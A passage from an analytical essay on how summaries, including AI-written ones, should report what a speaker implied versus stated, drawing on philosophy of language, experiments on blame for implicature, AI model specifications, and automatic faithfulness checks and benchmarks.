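"She suggested" still attributes the implication to the councillor, because it means that she intended the hint. "The comparison suggests" means only that her words are evidence for something. A summarizer should keep "she suggested" for when the record shows that she was hinting, for instance because she accepted a colleague's reading of the remark.

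"She probably thinks" has a different fault. It tells readers how confident the summarizer is, but not which words the guess rests on.

The "would" in "this would mean" makes the consequence depend on a condition, so the summarizer has to state the condition too. A summarizer who writes "since the council cannot fund both" asserts that the council lacks the money, whereas "if the council cannot fund both" leaves that open. Putting the condition inside the reported speech, as in "She said that if the council cannot fund both, the pool should close," attributes the whole conditional to her. "She said the roof needs mending, which would mean closing the pool" is ambiguous, because either she or the summarizer could have drawn the conclusion. It is safer to start a new sentence and say where the consequence comes from, as in "On the treasurer's figures, this would mean closing the pool."

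### Whose description is it?

A summarizer can also introduce an inference into a plain "she thinks" through the choice of a noun. Philosophers distinguish *de dicto* reports, which describe a belief in terms the believer would accept, from *de re* reports, which pick out the thing the belief is about in the reporter's own terms. W. V. Quine gave the standard example in 1956. Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes the man is a spy. He has also seen a man called Ortcutt at the beach, whom he regards as a pillar of the community. He doesn't realize that they are the same man. "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" is false *de dicto*, because Ralph would deny that Ortcutt is a spy, but true *de re*, because the man he suspects is Ortcutt.

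Suppose the councillor had said outright, "That £400,000 should have gone to the roof," without knowing that the money came from a grant for disabled swimmers. The reasoning behind a careless summary would go as follows:

1. She thinks the £400,000 should have gone to the roof.
2. The £400,000 was the grant for disabled swimmers.
3. So she thinks the grant for disabled swimmers should have gone to the roof.

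The conclusion is true if we read it *de re* and false if we read it *de dicto*. Readers can't tell from its grammar which reading to choose, and most will probably take it *de dicto* and think her callous. A fact-checker could easily pass it, because every word about the money is accurate.

Summarizers have to use some of their own terms. They must replace "that money" and "the man who spoke earlier" with something a stranger can follow, and readers may need to know that the man a politician praised ten years ago is now on trial. On Robert Brandom's account in *Making It Explicit* (1994), someone who gives a *de re* report takes responsibility for the description and attributes only the rest to the believer. A summary can show this division by putting the description in its own sentence: "She said the £400,000 should have gone to the roof. The money came from a grant for disabled swimmers,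 which she did not mention." If the record shows that she didn't know about the grant, the summarizer should say that instead, because "did not mention" can suggest she was hiding it.

*De re* reporting doesn't justify sentence 6. It lets a reporter redescribe what her belief is about, but "closing the pool" isn't another description of mending the roof.

### Objections to labels

Mentioning an implication can make readers believe that the person holds it. In 1981 Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines that accused someone of wrongdoing, asked whether he had done it, or denied that he had. Readers thought nearly as badly of him after the question as after the accusation, and even the denial left a worse impression than a neutral headline. A summary that says "She did not say that she wants to close the pool" may therefore make readers suspect that she does.

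The reply is that a summarizer should be much more selective about which implications it labels. The suggestion in sentence 4 is already present in the councillor's remark, and many readers would notice it unaided. Few people would think of closing the pool, so a summary should leave out the rewritten sentence 6 unless somebody at the meeting raised the cost or the user asks about it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an assistant with a good reason to mention a damaging implication will do some damage however it words it.

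Readers may also remember an inference but forget that it was labeled as the summarizer's own. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students no longer connected the content with its source. Later experiments reproduced the effect only under some conditions. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found in 1988 that it appeared reliably when the reason for distrust came after the message, but not when it came before. If this carries over to summaries, a disclaimer such as "She did not say so, but" should come before the inference.

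Evidence on hedged AI statements is modestly encouraging. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. That counts in favour of "I infer" over "this may suggest". But the experiment measured how people used the answers they were given, and a hedge about a medical fact is not quite the same as a label identifying whose view something is.

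A summarizer can also plan for the label to get lost. If someone drops the first half of "She did not say so, but she may want to close the pool", the rest is still a claim about the councillor. If someone drops the condition from the rewritten sentence 6, the rest is "mending the roof this year would mean closing the pool", which may be wrong about the budget but doesn't misreport anybody.

Labelling inferences makes a summary longer. Sentence 4 has 11 words in its original form, while the quoted example at the start has 36. At those lengths, summarizing a meeting with twenty speakers would take 720 words instead of 220. Defenders can reply that most remarks need no labelled inference, and that software can show the inferences only when a reader asks for them. But a reader who never asks sees two unconnected facts, which is the same complaint made against literal summaries.

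For some remarks, labeling the inference would be silly and wordy. "He asked whether she could pass the salt, which suggests that he wanted it" makes an obvious request sound uncertain. The view needs an exception for requests and replies that have only one sensible reading, and people will disagree about how far that exception extends. I would keep it narrow in political debates, where speakers have more reason to dispute a reading later.

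The hardest objection concerns which implications the summarizer chooses to state. Suppose a summary adds that the councillor's proposal would mean closing the pool, but doesn't add that the treasurer's would leave classroom roofs leaking for another winter. Even if both inferences are sound, the summary favours the treasurer. An assistant can ask the same question about every speaker's proposal, such as what it would cost and who would pay. This catches crude bias, but the choice of question also favours somebody, since asking about cost tends to make spending proposals look worse. Letting the user choose the question helps more, because the user then knows what the assistant was looking for.

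### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies' models should behave. Neither seems to contain a rule on when a model may attribute an unstated view to a person it is summarizing. The closest rule concerns users. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the October 2026 revision of the Spec requires models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. A model shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask.

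This applies the labelled-inference view to users. If anything, the case for extending it to the councillor seems stronger, because she usually can't correct a wrong guess immediately, as a user can.

In the revision, OpenAI also warns against replacing a person's judgement with a prediction of it. It objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made. Sentence 6 makes the same mistake about the councillor.

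OpenAI nevertheless wants its models to infer a good deal. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the revised Spec, it argues that models must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. An earlier version, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), shows how hard it is to label every inference. In one of its model answers, a user asks for flights to London and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and the assistant lists its plan and asks whether it sounds right. One item reads "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", which is a labelled inference. Another sets a total budget of $4,000, though the user never mentioned a budget and nothing marks the figure as the assistant's own. The user can still correct it before the assistant books anything, but someone who read the list as a summary of the request would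 think the user had set the limit.

For third parties, only the general honesty rules apply. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should by default not mislead anyone, either through intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. This counts against writing "she said" for something the model knows it inferred, and it can also count against a literal summary that deliberately omits an obvious threat. Labelling the inference avoids both problems. But a model that sincerely misreads the councillor doesn't break the rule, so the rule doesn't settle how much evidence a model needs before writing "she thinks". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about what they are uncertain about under the 2026 revision, which at least supports labelling guesses.

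Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a broader rule against deception. The rule covers false impressions created by selective emphasis or misleading implicature, so a set of accurate labels that all embarrass one side could violate it. Under the constitution, Claude should also interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous.

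The 2025 Spec lets users request an argument from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and its examples include a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys. The constitution asks Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that their holders would recognize and endorse, which combines the steelman with the ideological Turing test. Both passages describe arguments for a position, so neither permits a model to tell readers that a particular councillor made the argument.

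Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. He complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. One example KIberblick describes seems open to this complaint. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when the payee's bank details have changed, and hardly anyone would disagree. The councillor's remark would be a more useful example because it has three plausible readings.

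An assistant can also endorse someone else's inference. A user who asks "Why does the councillor want to close the pool?" assumes sentence 6, and an assistant that answers with a list of reasons confirms it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Here the assistant should answer that the councillor did not say she wants to close the pool, and then report what she did say. The risk of planting the idea is much smaller here, because the user already has it.

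## Whether people hold speakers to what they only implied

The six views differ partly over a matter of fact. Fricker thinks a speaker takes full responsibility only for what she states, while Bonalumi and colleagues think she is responsible for whatever makes her remark relevant. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people treat speakers. They usually tell participants a story in which a message turns out to be false, then ask what should happen to the person who sent it.

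### The missing projector

In *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) gave each participant one of four office stories. In one, the participant is a new supervisor with a presentation to give. The projector is missing, so she emails her team. Adam replies that Louis took it to the central office. Joe replies only, "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday." She writes to Louis, and later learns that somebody had misplaced the projector and that Louis had used a different one. Both replies were misleading, but what Joe stated was true.

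The participant then chooses which colleague should get a demeaning project, a measure of punishment, and which to ask about kindergartens, a measure of trust in a matter unrelated to projectors. Finally, she says whether Joe meant that someone had removed the projector from the conference room. The researchers kept only the participants who answered yes.

Of the 41 people who compared a stated message with an implied one and passed this check, 30 (73 per cent) preferred to trust the colleague who had implied it, as did 35 of 50 (70 per cent) in a replication. Neither colleague was punished significantly more often than the other. In the original experiment, 26 of 41 punished the colleague who had stated the message, and the replication split 25 to 25. Among 37 other participants who compared a colleague who was "sure" with one who was "not sure", 31 trusted the unsure colleague and 27 punished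 the confident one. Admitting doubt therefore protected a speaker from both distrust and punishment, while the protection from implying a message was clear only for distrust.

A forced choice shows only which colleague people prefer. Without a third colleague who got it right, we can't tell whether Joe lost nearly as much trust as Adam or hardly any.

### The people who didn't think Joe meant it

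The exclusions may matter more for summaries than the main result. Across the four stories, 210 people read an implied message, and 130 (62 per cent) either denied that the speaker meant it or said they didn't know, even though the researchers had written the remarks to convey that message and had put a second colleague's explicit version next to each one as a clue. In the replication, the same criteria excluded 35 of 85 people.

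Some of the 62 per cent may have noticed the implication when they first read the message, since they were asked about it only at the end, after they had learned that the message was false and had chosen whom to trust. Someone who first thought Joe was explaining where the projector was might decide, on learning otherwise, that he had only mentioned a presentation. People may also have wanted their answer to fit the choice they had just made. But readers of a summary often already know how things turned out, too.

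The exclusions also change the result on punishment. In a footnote, Mazzarella and colleagues report the figures with everyone included. Of the 104 people who compared a stated message with an implied one, 86 trusted the colleague who had implied it, and 77 punished the one who had stated it. Both differences are significant. Subtracting the 41 people in the main analysis leaves the 63 who were excluded, of whom 56 trusted the implying colleague and 51 punished the stating one. Their answers make sense if they thought Joe never meant that Louis had the projector, since he would then have done nothing wrong. The people who thought he did mean it were far more evenly divided on whom to punish. Much of the disagreement about whether to blame Joe is therefore about what he meant, which a summarizer also has to decide before writing "he said".

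### Presuppositions

People judged speakers about as harshly for presupposing a false message as for stating it. In one story, a colleague writes "He is late again" about a man who had been on time the day before, while another says outright that the man was late on both days. Across the original stories, 43 people showed no significant preference between the speaker who presupposed the false message and the one who stated it. In a follow-up with a wider range of presuppositions, 151 people split almost exactly in half on both which speaker to trust and which to punish. With that many people, an even split gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 42 to 58 per cent, so a strong preference either way is unlikely.

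This supports holding the councillor to sentence 3, that the roof leaked before. Her "still" works much like "again". However, the follow-up's one hint of a difference involved "again", where 16 of 21 people punished the speaker who had stated the message. That result is not significant after correcting for the number of words tested. A further experiment with 74 people, using "again", "also", "too" and "even", found no significant difference.

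People also hold speakers to what their questions presuppose. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues found that ordinary speakers count a question as a lie if the asker means to convey a presupposition she believes is false. By that standard, the resident who asked when the council stopped caring about the school could be lying. But the finding is about people who ask such questions, so it doesn't show that the councillor accepts the presupposition by answering.

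### Broken promises

Bonalumi and colleagues tested promises, trying to separate how explicit a promise is from how much the other person relies on it, since the two usually go together. In one story, Jack needs the €200 that Ben owes him to pay his rent by Monday. Ben says, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back," and pays on Thursday. In a second version, Ben explicitly promises to pay "before Monday". In a third, he makes the same explicit promise, but the rent isn't due until Friday, so Jack doesn't rely on the Monday deadline.

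Participants rated, from 0 to 5, whether the speaker owed an apology, whether they would rely on him in future, and whether he had failed to live up to his promise. The first study analysed responses from 255 people. The second used promises that hearers had to infer entirely, such as a promise to bring food when the speaker answers "Sure, I'll be there!" to an invitation to a lunch where every guest has to bring some. The third used a video and a comic strip, and the researchers analysed the responses to each separately because they differed so much.

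| Study | People | What the speaker said in the implied version | Apology | Future reliance | Broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | "I will definitely pay you back" | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = .053) |
| 2 | 294 | "Sure, I'll be there!" | No significant difference | No significant difference | Explicit rated worse (p = .046) |
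| 3A | 153 | "You can leave it here" (a laptop in a café) | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 3B | 157 | "I am gonna fetch something" (umbrellas) | Explicit rated worse | No significant difference | Explicit rated worse |

(The first two studies each had a second story as well, about watering plants and proofreading a thesis.)

Explicit promises generally got milder ratings when nobody relied on them than when somebody did. The exception is 3A, where the ratings did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. Bonalumi and colleagues suggest that the change to the story was too subtle, since the promise to watch the laptop still mattered with friends at the café table. In 3B, people rated an explicit promise that nobody relied on as *more* broken than an implied promise that somebody did, which is hard to explain if reliance matters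 and wording doesn't.

The stories changed the harm as well as the reliance. When the rent is due on Friday and Ben pays on Thursday, Jack loses nothing. People may have demanded fewer apologies for that reason, rather than because they thought Ben had committed himself to less.

Bonalumi and colleagues conclude that people hold speakers to what they mean and not simply to what they say. The table supports a weaker claim. A non-significant result means that the data are consistent with no difference, but they may also be consistent with a fairly large one. In the broken-promise results from the first two studies, a p-value of .053 counts as "no difference" and one of .046 as a difference, though they are nearly the same evidence.

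The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplied each p-value by three because they made three comparisons. This is a sensible precaution when claiming that a difference exists, but it makes a nonsignificant result more likely, which favors researchers claiming that there is no difference. Without the correction, the p-value of .053 would have been about .018. To show that people treat implied and explicit promises alike, researchers should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps half a point on the scale, and then show that the plausible range of differences lies within that limit.

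### Assertions, denials and lies

*Speech act matters* (Yuan and Lyu, 2022) compared assertions and promises in one study. For assertions, participants held speakers more to what they said than to what they implied, but for promises they held speakers equally to both. Participants were also more certain of the implicature when it came from a promise, and Yuan and Lyu think this explains the result. The councillor's remark is an assertion and sentence 4 is far from certain, so people would probably hold her to sentence 4 less than to what she said.

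Hall and Mazzarella also found that people held speakers less accountable for implied falsehoods. When the speakers were deceptive, people held them more accountable if context had to complete the explicit statement than if it only expanded a statement that was already complete. This gives some support to the strict summarizer's drafting rule of completing a speaker's sentences but not expanding them.

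Speakers often deny an implication when someone objects to it. *Beyond the explicit/implicit dichotomy* (Bonalumi, Mahr, Marie and Pouscoulous, 2022) tested whether this works. In one of its stories a bartender, Elliot, says, "I'll finish this cocktail and change the keg," and then doesn't do them in that order. He conveys the order strongly in the version where many customers are waiting, because it matters then, and only weakly in the version with few customers. In half the versions, Elliot answers the complaint by saying that he never promised to do things in that order. The order in this story fills out the sentence Elliot said, but half of the stories used implicatures instead.

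Among 387 participants, a denial reduced blame when the speaker had conveyed the message weakly or by implicature. It didn't reduce blame when the message was strong or when it filled out the speaker's own sentence, and based on the fitted model, it seems to have increased blame when both were true. Since sentence 4 is an implicature and only one of three plausible readings, a denial from the councillor would probably reduce the blame on her, but she can't make one if she never sees the summary. When the message was strong and the speaker denied nothing, however, implicatures attracted more blame than the filled-out sentences, perhaps because the stories differed in other ways. The experiment also didn't include fully explicit promises to compare with either.

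Before this experiment, the researchers asked other people whether the speakers meant the implied messages, without telling them that anyone would break a commitment. For the eight stories used in the experiment, about 96 per cent of answers were yes, compared with 38 per cent for the implied messages in the office stories. The researchers had picked those eight stories because they scored well, which must account for some of the gap. Asking people before they knew the story's outcome may also account for some of it.

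Research on lying gives the strongest support for holding speakers to what they imply. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2021), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, analysed responses from 371 people to fourteen stories. In one, Robert wants to damage Ben's reputation and tells friends, "In the hotel bar I saw Ben kissing a woman!" Robert knew the woman was Ben's wife. Participants rated ten of the fourteen deceptive implicatures as lies, on average. The more committed a speaker seemed to the false implication, the more his remark counted as a lie, with a correlation of .87 across the stories, even though different people gave the two sets of ratings.

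But average commitment ranged from 3.5 to 6.3 on a seven-point scale, so implicatures don't all commit people to the same degree. The stories also explained why each speaker said what he said. Robert's friends didn't know his motive, and a summarizer usually doesn't know the speaker's. In an earlier experiment that Wiegmann and colleagues review, the stories left the motive implicit, and 20 participants rated most of the 15 deceptive implicatures on the "not a lie" side of the scale.

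Reins and Wiegmann (2021) also found that people mostly call false implicatures lies. But when asked directly, participants thought speakers were less committed to implicatures than to messages that fill out a sentence, and could deny implicatures more easily.

The 2025 preprint *Take my word for it* gives some reason to doubt that people judge a speaker's commitment to each level of meaning separately. In its first experiment, whether an implied claim was true affected how committed the speaker seemed to his explicit claim, even though the truth of one didn't depend on the other. The truth of the explicit claim didn't affect how committed he seemed to the implied one. Trust in the speaker depended on the truth of both. If this carries over to summaries, attributing a false complaint to the councillor could also make readers doubt that she stands by her true statement about the roof.

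### How far the results conflict

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. People discount implied messages most clearly when the speaker is reporting a fact. After a broken promise, they are about as reluctant to rely on the speaker again whether he stated the promise or only implied it, but in two of the four comparisons in the table they were less willing to say that he had broken an implied one. A hearer can think that Ben let Jack down but never strictly promised to pay by Monday.

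Trust also means different things in these experiments. Pozzi, Bangerter and Mazzarella (2024) distinguish epistemic trust, which is relying on someone's word, from practical trust, which is relying on them to act as expected. The kindergarten question measures epistemic trust, and the promise studies mostly measure practical trust. Blame doesn't consistently change with either kind. In the projector experiment, implying a message affected trust but had no clear effect on punishment, and in the bartender experiment, a denial affected blame but not trust.

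How the question is asked probably matters too. Suppose everyone trusted Joe a tenth of a point more than Adam. In a forced choice, everyone would pick Joe, but a study that showed each colleague to a different group and compared average ratings would probably find no significant difference. Mazzarella's forced choices and Bonalumi's ratings could therefore reflect the same small effect.

### From judging speakers to judging summaries

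None of these experiments seems to have tested a third party's summary. Participants generally knew the speaker's words and the situation when they judged her, but readers of a summary often don't. Most of the messages were also factual claims or promises that events could prove wrong. The councillor's complaint is an opinion, so events can't prove it wrong in the same way. People could ask her to defend it, but few of these studies measured whether people think a speaker should have to do that.

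*The Verbatim Access Effect* describes experiments in which a speaker gave participants feedback on a decoy task. The speaker began, "I'm not suggesting that you're responding too slowly, but", and then said it was important to give the first response that came to mind. Participants were later less likely to agree that the speaker had *said* they were too slow if they could read or hear the exact words again. Telling them to think carefully about what was said had no such effect. According to *The Verbatim Access Effect*, then, access to the exact words made the difference, and a summary that leaves them out may make "she said" look more justified than it is.

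Nicolle and Clark, in *Experimental pragmatics and what is said*, found that under some conditions people choose an implicature when asked for the best paraphrase of what a speaker said. So readers won't always object when a report uses "she said" for something the speaker clearly hinted. The finding shows how loosely people use "said", but it doesn't show that the councillor would accept the report.

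To test this directly, researchers could ask councillors to make short remarks at a mock budget meeting and then write down privately what they meant, before anyone else comments. Each remark would get four summaries: a literal report, "she said" with the implication, "she thinks" with the implication, and a literal report followed by a labelled inference. The councillors would say which summaries they accept. Other people would read either one of the summaries or the full transcript and, before learning whether the councillor meant the implied complaint, rate from 1 to 7 how far she should have to defend it. Afterwards, half would read a denial from her and rate how much they trust her and how much they trust the summarizer.

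The important comparison is between readers of the transcript and readers of each summary. If transcript readers rate her commitment to the complaint at 4 and readers of the "she thinks" summary rate it at 6, the summary has added two points of commitment. If readers of the summary that labels the inference also rate it at 6, the label hasn't prevented the increase. The councillors' private notes would then show whether the transcript readers were right about her.

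To show that a summary adds *nothing*, the researchers would need to decide in advance how small a difference counts as nothing. Suppose they choose half a point, and ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5, roughly what Wiegmann and colleagues found for commitment. Each group then needs about 2 × (3.29 × 1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 195 readers to give a 90 per cent chance of confirming that two truly equal groups are equal within that limit. (The 3.29 comes from the chosen error rates, 5 per cent for each of the two one-sided tests and 10 per cent for missing true equality.) Testing four summaries and a transcript would take five groups, or nearly a thousand people. They should read many different remarks, since a result for a remark about a leaking roof might not hold for others.

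## Whether faithfulness checks can tell a sound inference from an invented one

Developers can't recruit a thousand readers for every summary, so they rely on automatic checks that estimate faithfulness, the degree to which a source text supports a summary's statements. A good check would pass "She said the roof leaks" and reject "She cares little about swimmers". It would also need a way to handle sentence 4, "She thinks the pool money should have gone to the roof", which is a reasonable guess about the councillor's view but not something she said.

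### How the checks work

An *entailment model* reads two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Developers train it on pairs of texts that people have labelled. A typical check then runs as follows:

1. Split the source into passages and the summary into sentences.
2. Score every summary sentence against every passage.
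3. Keep each sentence's best score.
4. Average these scores, or flag any sentence whose score falls below a threshold.

The third step causes trouble when a statement rests on two passages that are far apart, because neither supports it alone.

A *question-answering check* generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. From "The council spent £400,000 on the pool", it might generate "How much did the council spend on the pool?" The method works well for names and figures. For sentence 4, the question might be "What does she think the pool money should have gone to?" A cautious system would find no answer in her remark, but a looser one might answer "the roof", the only other thing she mentioned, and the two answers would match.

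Some checks first split the summary into claims, because one long sentence can mix true and false ones. Min and Song (2026), in *Don't Scroll Back*, use one prompt to break each sentence into separate facts and another to test each fact against the transcript. The faithfulness score is the fraction of facts that pass. Splitting can drop an attribution, though. If sentence 4 becomes "The pool money should have gone to the roof", the check will test a claim about council spending instead of a claim about the councillor.

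Finally, developers can use a general-purpose *language model as a judge*, giving it the source, the summary and a set of rules, and asking for a verdict with reasons. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) set up a debate in which an Advocate argues that a sentence is faithful, a Skeptic argues that it isn't, and an Adjudicator gives a tentative verdict to help human annotators decide. They also found that models are systematically biased when grading their own summaries, which is a reason to use a different model as the judge.

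### Three sentences through an entailment check

Suppose the source, D, is a transcript of the councillor's remark. D ⊨ s means that the sentence s must be true if D is true.

Sentence 2, "She said more than £300,000 went to the pool", will pass because the figure she gave is higher than that. Strictly, D doesn't entail that she *said* this, since people don't say everything that follows from their words. Most checks don't make this distinction. That does little harm here, but it would also let a summary report any consequence of her words as something she said. The check also doesn't penalize the summary for omitting the exact figure.

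Sentence 4 fails a strict test. She could add without contradiction that she was glad of the pool, so the right label is "neutral". "She cares little about swimmers" gets the same label, although her remark is decent evidence for sentence 4 and almost no evidence for this one. A trained model may be less strict, because the people who labelled its examples probably judged what a reader would conclude rather than what they could prove. It might then label sentence 4 "entailment", as it would "She said the roof leaks". A numerical score wouldn't help much either, because a score of 0.6 is the weight the model gives its label, not a 60 per cent chance that she holds the view.

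Sentence 6, "She is committed to closing the pool", is also neutral if the source contains only her remark. But suppose the developer adds the council's accounts to the source so that the check can verify budget figures, and the accounts show that closing the pool is the only way to pay for the roof. A model that mainly matches content may then pass the sentence because the source now links mending the roof with closing the pool, even though the accounts contain nothing about what she has decided.

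### "Their son"

Summaries contain many sentences like sentence 4. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) discusses a conversation in which Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick Johnny up. She answers that she is working late too, and that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". He probably is, but nobody says so, and he could be Betsy's child from an earlier relationship.

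In another example of circumstantial inference, Peyton has been asking Cameron for a video game, and Cameron begins his reply with "Honey". The summary called Peyton his daughter. Greg also calls Betsy "honey", but there the word has to indicate a partner rather than a child. Ferracane and colleagues think such guesses can be reasonable in casual chat, because people leave out what they both know, as Grice's maxim of quantity predicts. The researchers would worry more if a summary of a medical consultation described the patient as diabetic based on talk about blood sugar.

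Two linguists marked the unsupported parts of summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B. About 23 per cent of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one unsupported part. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38 per cent of the two models' errors, compared with 1 per cent for BART, an older model trained specifically to summarize. Part of this increase comes from a fall in cruder mistakes such as errors of logic, which made up over half of BART's errors but only 17 per cent of the newer models'. In 58 per cent of the newer models' reference errors, the model credited information or a statement to the wrong source, compared with 5 per cent for BART.

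The checks available at the time did badly. Ferracane and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries that a check catches and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing scores about 50 per cent. On the newer models' summaries, two question-answering checks and two entailment checks all scored between 40 and 50 per cent. ChatGPT scored about 60 per cent when asked directly whether a summary was consistent with the dialogue. The best method, which scored 70 per cent, used a separate prompt for each type of error, including circumstantial inference, then another to verify each suspect phrase.

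### Outside knowledge and the VeriGray benchmark

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduce VeriGray, a benchmark that puts some of the doubtful cases in a separate class. E stands for knowledge about the world from outside the document, and ¬s means "not s".

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation or state in s |
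| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but something in s has no such equivalent |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s |

They add a label for sentences with no factual content, and call a sentence ambiguous if it falls into different classes on different readings. Their example of an out-dependent sentence is from a summary of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article mentions that he collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters six times. A golf fan will see this as a paraphrase, but other readers would have to look up the connection.

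Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries and found that the source supported 74 per cent, 15 per cent were fabricated or contradicted the source, and about 9 per cent depended on outside knowledge. About 6 per cent of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B. But GPT-5 also tied with DeepSeek-V3 for the highest share of sentences that depended on outside knowledge or were ambiguous, at 16 per cent, even though the prompt told it to rely solely on the passage.

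GPT-5's 6 per cent and GPT-4's 23 per cent aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of summaries. VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences. If each sentence has an independent 6 per cent chance of being unfaithful, then 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 per cent, of summaries contain at least one unfaithful sentence. Independence is a fair approximation, since Ding and colleagues found that an error in one sentence did little to predict an error in the next. The source texts and the rules also differed, so the two figures don't show whether models improved. They also don't cover models released since GPT-5.

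Ding and colleagues also tested checks on the benchmark. GPT-5 did best when it could consult web pages, with a balanced accuracy of 83.6 per cent. It caught 72 per cent of the unfaithful sentences, and 75 per cent of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. An entailment-based check called InFusE scored 46.8 per cent. But this comparison excluded the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, where the verdict is most open to dispute. When the judges had to sort sentences into all the classes, they missed most of the out-dependent ones and usually called them faithful. The annotators had also already collected the web pages as evidence, so a judge searching the open web would have a harder task.

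Such a judge is still useful if a developer accepts only the sentences it labels "explicitly supported" and sends the rest to a person. With GPT-5 and the web pages, this method accepted over 60 per cent of the sentences, and fewer than 4 per cent of those were unfaithful. Sentence 1 would probably be accepted, and sentences 4 to 7 would go to the person, who would need a rule for deciding which to accept.

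### Where implicatures fit

VeriGray's definitions don't settle what to do with sentence 4. Ding and colleagues exclude pragmatic knowledge (how people use language in context) from E and treat it as part of every document's background. Hearers use this knowledge to work out implicatures, so the document would seem to support them. But the definitions also require logical implication, and an implicature can't meet that standard.

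Let P be the pragmatic knowledge, and let c be the councillor's disclaimer, "I was glad we built the pool." In logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, so if D ∪ P ⊨ s, then D ∪ P ∪ {c} ⊨ s. But no sensible listener would still infer sentence 4 after hearing the disclaimer. For sentence 4 to follow logically, P would need a false premise such as "anyone who mentions a leak and then a pool bill is complaining about the pool." Adding "usually" makes the premise true, but then sentence 4 no longer follows.

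An annotator could therefore defend three labels for sentence 4. It is implicitly supported if pragmatic knowledge counts, as the definition of E suggests, fabricated if the logical symbols have their normal meanings, and ambiguous if the annotator considers all three readings of her remark. The prompt that Ding and colleagues gave the judges steers them towards "fabricated" when any part of a sentence is stronger or more certain than the document. Annotators marked fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences as ambiguous. The documents, which include many news stories, may contain few hints, or the annotators may have settled such cases some other way. We can't tell which, because the results don't separate implicatures from other supported or fabricated content.

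One fix would be to add a separate class for claims that a text conveys but doesn't logically imply. A claim would belong there if competent readers infer it from the text but stop inferring it once the speaker adds a disclaimer.

### Errors about who said what

The checks described so far mostly test whether a statement is true to the source. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, also check how summaries attribute statements to speakers. Their annotators examined summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of 192 conversations between people and AI assistants. The error categories include *speaker misattribution*, which means crediting words to the wrong person, and *viewpoint distortion*, which means presenting something a speaker said as a fact, as in "The roof leaks" for "She said the roof leaks". About 21 per cent of the summaries had a viewpoint distortion.

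This is the reverse of the problem with sentence 4, since the summary removes an attribution it should have kept. This also makes other attributions harder to judge, because if a summary drops "she said" from half of its sentences, readers can't tell which of them report the councillor's views and which the summarizer added.

VeriGray, by Ding and colleagues, applies the opposite rule. It treats quotations from a named source as reliable, so a summary may state their content as fact. "The roof leaks" would be faithful on VeriGray but distorted on the other benchmark. Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that viewpoint distortion is a subjective category. They would tolerate such distortion in low-stakes summaries but not in a record of a conversation between a client and a bank.

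They also tested models as judges, giving them a definition and examples of each error:

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 71% | 73% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78% | 57% |
| Explanation added by the summarizer | 73% | 73% |
| Changed meaning | 55% | 52% |

(The figures are balanced accuracy for whole summaries.)

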